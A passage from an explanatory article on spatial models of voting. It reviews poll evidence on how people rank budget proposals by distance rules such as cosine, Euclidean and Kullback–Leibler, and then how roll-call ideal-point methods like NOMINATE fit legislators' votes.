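| Cosine | 69% | 59% | 70% | 52% | – | 110 of 323 |

In all ten answers, 42 per cent of the participants followed one of their poll's two rules. Somebody answering at random would do so about once in 500 attempts, so many people had a consistent way of judging. But even when one exception was allowed, 47 per cent matched neither rule. Excusing choices in which the better option was at most 15 per cent better changed little. Because the polls used only pairs on which the rules disagreed, the percentage of people matching a rule would be higher for ordinary pairs of budgets.

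Cosine similarity did best, and it is close to the spatial model because it ranks budgets by their angle from the ideal budget. This angle is symmetric, is zero only if the two budgets are the same, and obeys the triangle inequality, so it is a distance, though not one of the three usual ones. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is not a distance, since it changes when the ideal and actual budgets are swapped.

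When one budget was closer to their ideal than another on some items and farther on none, people mostly chose it. Of 87 participants, 66 did so in all ten questions and 13 more in nine. In another poll, 88 per cent of answers favoured a budget part of the way from the alternative to the participant's ideal. People disagree about how to weigh a gain on one item against a loss on another. This trade-off doesn't arise when options lie on a line, where the median voter theorem requires only that voters prefer an option between their ideal and the alternative to the alternative itself.

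### Which item gets the money

City-block and Euclidean distance treat all items alike and increases like cuts of the same size. Amster and colleagues tested whether people choose this way by applying the same set of changes to different items. Only 8 of 73 participants always made the same choice regardless of which items changed. When the researchers reversed increases and cuts, 3 of 61 always made the same choice. Random answers would produce about one such participant.

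One small poll tested the spatial model more directly, keeping only participants whose ideal budget gave two items equal amounts. Someone whose ideal was (40, 30, 30) might be asked to choose between (40, 15, 45) and (40, 45, 15), which all five rules in the table rate as equally good. Yet 16 of the 31 participants favoured the same item in at least nine questions out of ten. Two people with the same ideal budget can therefore rank these alternatives in opposite ways, which the spatial model rules out.

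Giving each item its own weight could fix this if the weights can differ between voters. But only 12 of 65 participants gave answers consistent with fixed weights for the items, and none of 65 gave answers consistent with fixed weights for increases and cuts.

Another poll, which asked about budgets for two years, has less bearing on majority voting than its result suggests. Participants chose either their ideal budget in one year and a large departure from it in the other, or a smaller departure in each year, with the two adding up to the large one. If people add up distances over the two years, the triangle inequality implies that they should never prefer the two smaller departures. Most participants preferred them, and only 17 of 88 met the researchers' criterion for satisfying the inequality.

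But the result is what one would expect if displeasure grew with the square of the distance. Suppose the ideal is (30, 30, 40) and the large departure changes the items by −20, +10 and +10. This departure can be split into two smaller ones, with changes of −10, +10, 0 and −10, 0, +10. The Euclidean distance is 24.5 for the large departure and 28.3 for the two small ones together, which favours the large departure. The squared distance is 600 for the large departure and 400 for the two small ones together, which favours the split. Squaring distances doesn't change how anyone ranks the options within a single year, so every theorem about Euclidean distance would still apply to a voter like this. The test also assumes that people judge the two years separately, and about a third of participants in a preliminary poll did not do so consistently.

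The study has other limits. All participants came from one country, and most polls had between 30 and 90 usable answers. Participants had to choose even if they were indifferent, and their choices had no consequences. The results also depended on how the budget was described. In small polls with three items, more of the consistent participants followed the Kullback–Leibler rule than the Euclidean one for a national budget, but more followed the Euclidean rule for a city budget.

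The current version of the paper also gives two sets of totals. The abstract gives 82 polls with 3,408 responses, of which 1,778 passed the attention checks, while the description of the method gives 67 polls with 5,162 responses, of which 3,239 passed. The checks asked people to choose between their own ideal budget and another one. By the second set of totals, 37 per cent failed. Some of those who failed may have been careless, but the study cannot show how the rest would have judged the other pairs.

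### What legislators' votes can show

Political scientists often estimate ideal points from roll calls, the recorded votes of each legislator. The most widely used method, NOMINATE, and its Bayesian alternatives place legislators on one or two dimensions so that their yes and no votes are as likely as possible. These models usually predict most votes correctly, but this does not necessarily confirm that legislators vote by distance.

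Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Euclidean Ideal Point Estimation From Roll-Call Data via Distance-Based Bipartite Network Models*, explain why the formulas do not depend on distance as much as their motivation suggests. In the Bayesian model, a legislator at x compares the squared distances to the outcomes of a yes vote, y, and a no vote, n. The advantage of yes is

|x − n|² − |x − y|² = 2x·(y − n) + |n|² − |y|².

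The squares of x cancel, leaving a constant plus a weighted sum of the legislator's coordinates. A legislator who cares only about a bill's direction, and not about how far it goes, can cast exactly the same votes.

For example, suppose the current policy is at 2 on a scale from 0 to 10, and a bill would move it to 4. With squared distances, the advantage of voting yes is 4 for a legislator at 4, who would get their ideal policy, and 28 for one at 10, who would still be 6 away from theirs. In the model, the second legislator is therefore more likely to vote yes. With unsquared distances, the advantage would be 2 for both. All these versions agree about who prefers the bill and differ only in how certain each vote is. Many other things influence real votes, so it is hard to tell from them which version is right.

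Party loyalty can also produce a good fit. If every member votes with the party, two points on a line predict every vote, whatever the members think of the bills. Lee and colleagues simulated a legislature with two parties, each with a majority of 70 members and a faction of 10. Both standard methods classified the votes accurately but placed the four groups in roughly two clusters. Lee and colleagues' own model, in which the chance of a yes vote falls with the Euclidean distance between a legislator and a bill, separated the groups better. On votes in the US House of Representatives, it predicted about as well as the Bayesian model. Two different geometries thus fit the same votes, and neither fit shows how the members decided. The new model also leaves out the policy that would remain if the bill failed, so fitting it does not test whether legislators choose the closer of two options.

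The same caution applies to uncovered sets computed from estimated positions. Bianco and colleagues computed such sets for the US Senate's education bill of 1974. Amendments moved the bill from a liberal draft to a version inside the Senate's uncovered set but outside the Democratic majority's. This is evidence against the view that the majority party dictated the result. But the researchers inferred the senators' positions from votes by assuming a spatial model, whereas in the laboratory they had assigned the positions themselves.
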